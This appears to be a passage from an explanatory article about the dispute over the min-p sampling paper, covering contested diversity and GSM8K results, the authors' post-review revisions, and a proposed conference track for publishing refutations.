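Nguyen and colleagues point to min-p's large lead at a temperature of 2. The critics reply that nobody has to use that temperature, and that min-p itself does better at 1. If the disputed diversity score is 7.80, min-p at a temperature of 2 produced the most diverse stories in the study with some loss of quality, which would be a useful option for a writer. If the score is 5.80, those stories were both worse and less diverse than min-p's stories at 1. The critics took their figure from the ratings that Nguyen and colleagues had posted, so anyone can check it. A revised version of the paper, with figures from May 2025, still gives 7.80.

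The two sides also compared the samplers differently on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In the original paper, a small Mistral model at a temperature of 1.5 solved 18.4% of the problems with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. At a temperature of 0.7, it solved 35.2% with min-p and 36.1% with top-p. The critics compared the best score each sampler reached with equal tuning, in experiments that took about 6,000 GPU-hours. The sampler made little difference for 15 of 18 models, and top-p did better for the other three.

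Nguyen and colleagues objected that the critics had used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. The critics had copied that format from the Nguyen team's notebook. The critics repeated the experiments with the standard format and got nearly the same results, except that min-p now came out ahead on two of Google's Gemma models. Min-p clearly works at temperatures where other samplers fail, but there is little evidence that it improves the best text a model can produce.

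### What changed in the paper

The critique changed the published record. Nguyen and colleagues added the missing ratings. In a test with a language model as judge, they had reported the higher of two scores for min-p but the lower of two for top-p. The revised paper gives the higher score for both. They also withdrew a claim, which several reviewers had praised, that over 54,000 GitHub projects used min-p. That number came from a search that produced many false positives.

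In its place, the paper now cites the popularity of large programs that offer min-p as an option. Schaeffer and colleagues compared this to "publishing a book and then claiming credit for the library". The abstract still says that min-p improves quality and diversity and that people prefer it.

Schaeffer also objects to the procedure. The authors added the missing ratings in March 2025, after peer review had ended, so no reviewer judged the new version. They posted a public comment acknowledging some of the changes, but Schaeffer calls the comment misleading and incomplete. The authors were right to fix their paper, but ICLR approved a version with different evidence.

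### A track for refutations

The largest machine learning conferences generally have no editors who can attach corrections to accepted papers, and they can't force authors to withdraw a paper. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore proposed a "Refutations and Critiques" track at conferences such as NeurIPS, with the min-p critique as a sample submission. Reviewers would judge whether a critique was correct and whether it concerned an influential paper's central claims. The criticized authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. Reviewers would reject submissions that only complained about missing credit, so the track would not have helped the mathematicians who objected to OpenAI's missing citations.

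In 2021 NeurIPS started a special track for datasets and benchmarks because its main track gave researchers too little reason to work on them. Schaeffer and colleagues make the same argument about critiques.

Conferences already publish some good critiques. The 2021 paper on deep reinforcement learning won an award, and the critique of the human-feedback paper appeared at ICLR a year after the original did. The journal TMLR invites reproducibility studies and gives them a certificate. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that critiques are still harder to get accepted, since many reviewers don't care about the earlier paper and a few helped write it. Even at TMLR, one researcher had to push back hard against indifferent reviewers.

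A track might also attract petty complaints and feuds, and its papers could be wrong. Critics of a method for protecting image classifiers against manipulated pictures first claimed that the method was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise the claim. Letting the original authors take part in review should catch some such mistakes, but it would also give them a chance to delay or weaken a sound critique.

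The track would do little to speed up corrections, because conference review takes months. Its main benefit would be helping people who find the original paper also find the critique. Journals can already attach notes to papers, but they can also be slow. *Nature* took over two years to add its note to Google's chip paper.

Conferences can prevent some errors before publication. *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (2024) assessed more than 2,000 works released between 2020 and 2024 on criteria such as statistical tests and reproducibility. It found that conference checklists reduce some problems but aren't enough on their own to balance speed and rigor.

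### Do people go on using corrected papers?

Citation counts suggest that many readers of a disputed paper never see the dispute. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) and a 2019 critique of it in the online journal Distill. The critique has 2% as many citations as the original. This is weak evidence, because people may cite the original without relying on the disputed part. A better measure would be the share of later papers that cite the original for the disputed claim without mentioning the critique.

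Use of a method is also hard to interpret. Popular programs for running language models offer min-p, and Unsloth, which distributes modified open models, recommended it for DeepSeek's R1. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since min-p does help at high temperatures. But people who find the setting in a program aren't told there which claims about it have failed.

Corrections probably last best when people benefit from them without having to hear about them. Everyone who has loaded the Filipino dataset since a maintainer repaired its script has gotten the correct test set. Saved copies of papers don't update, so anyone who saved the October 2024 version of the min-p paper still has the claim about 54,000 projects.
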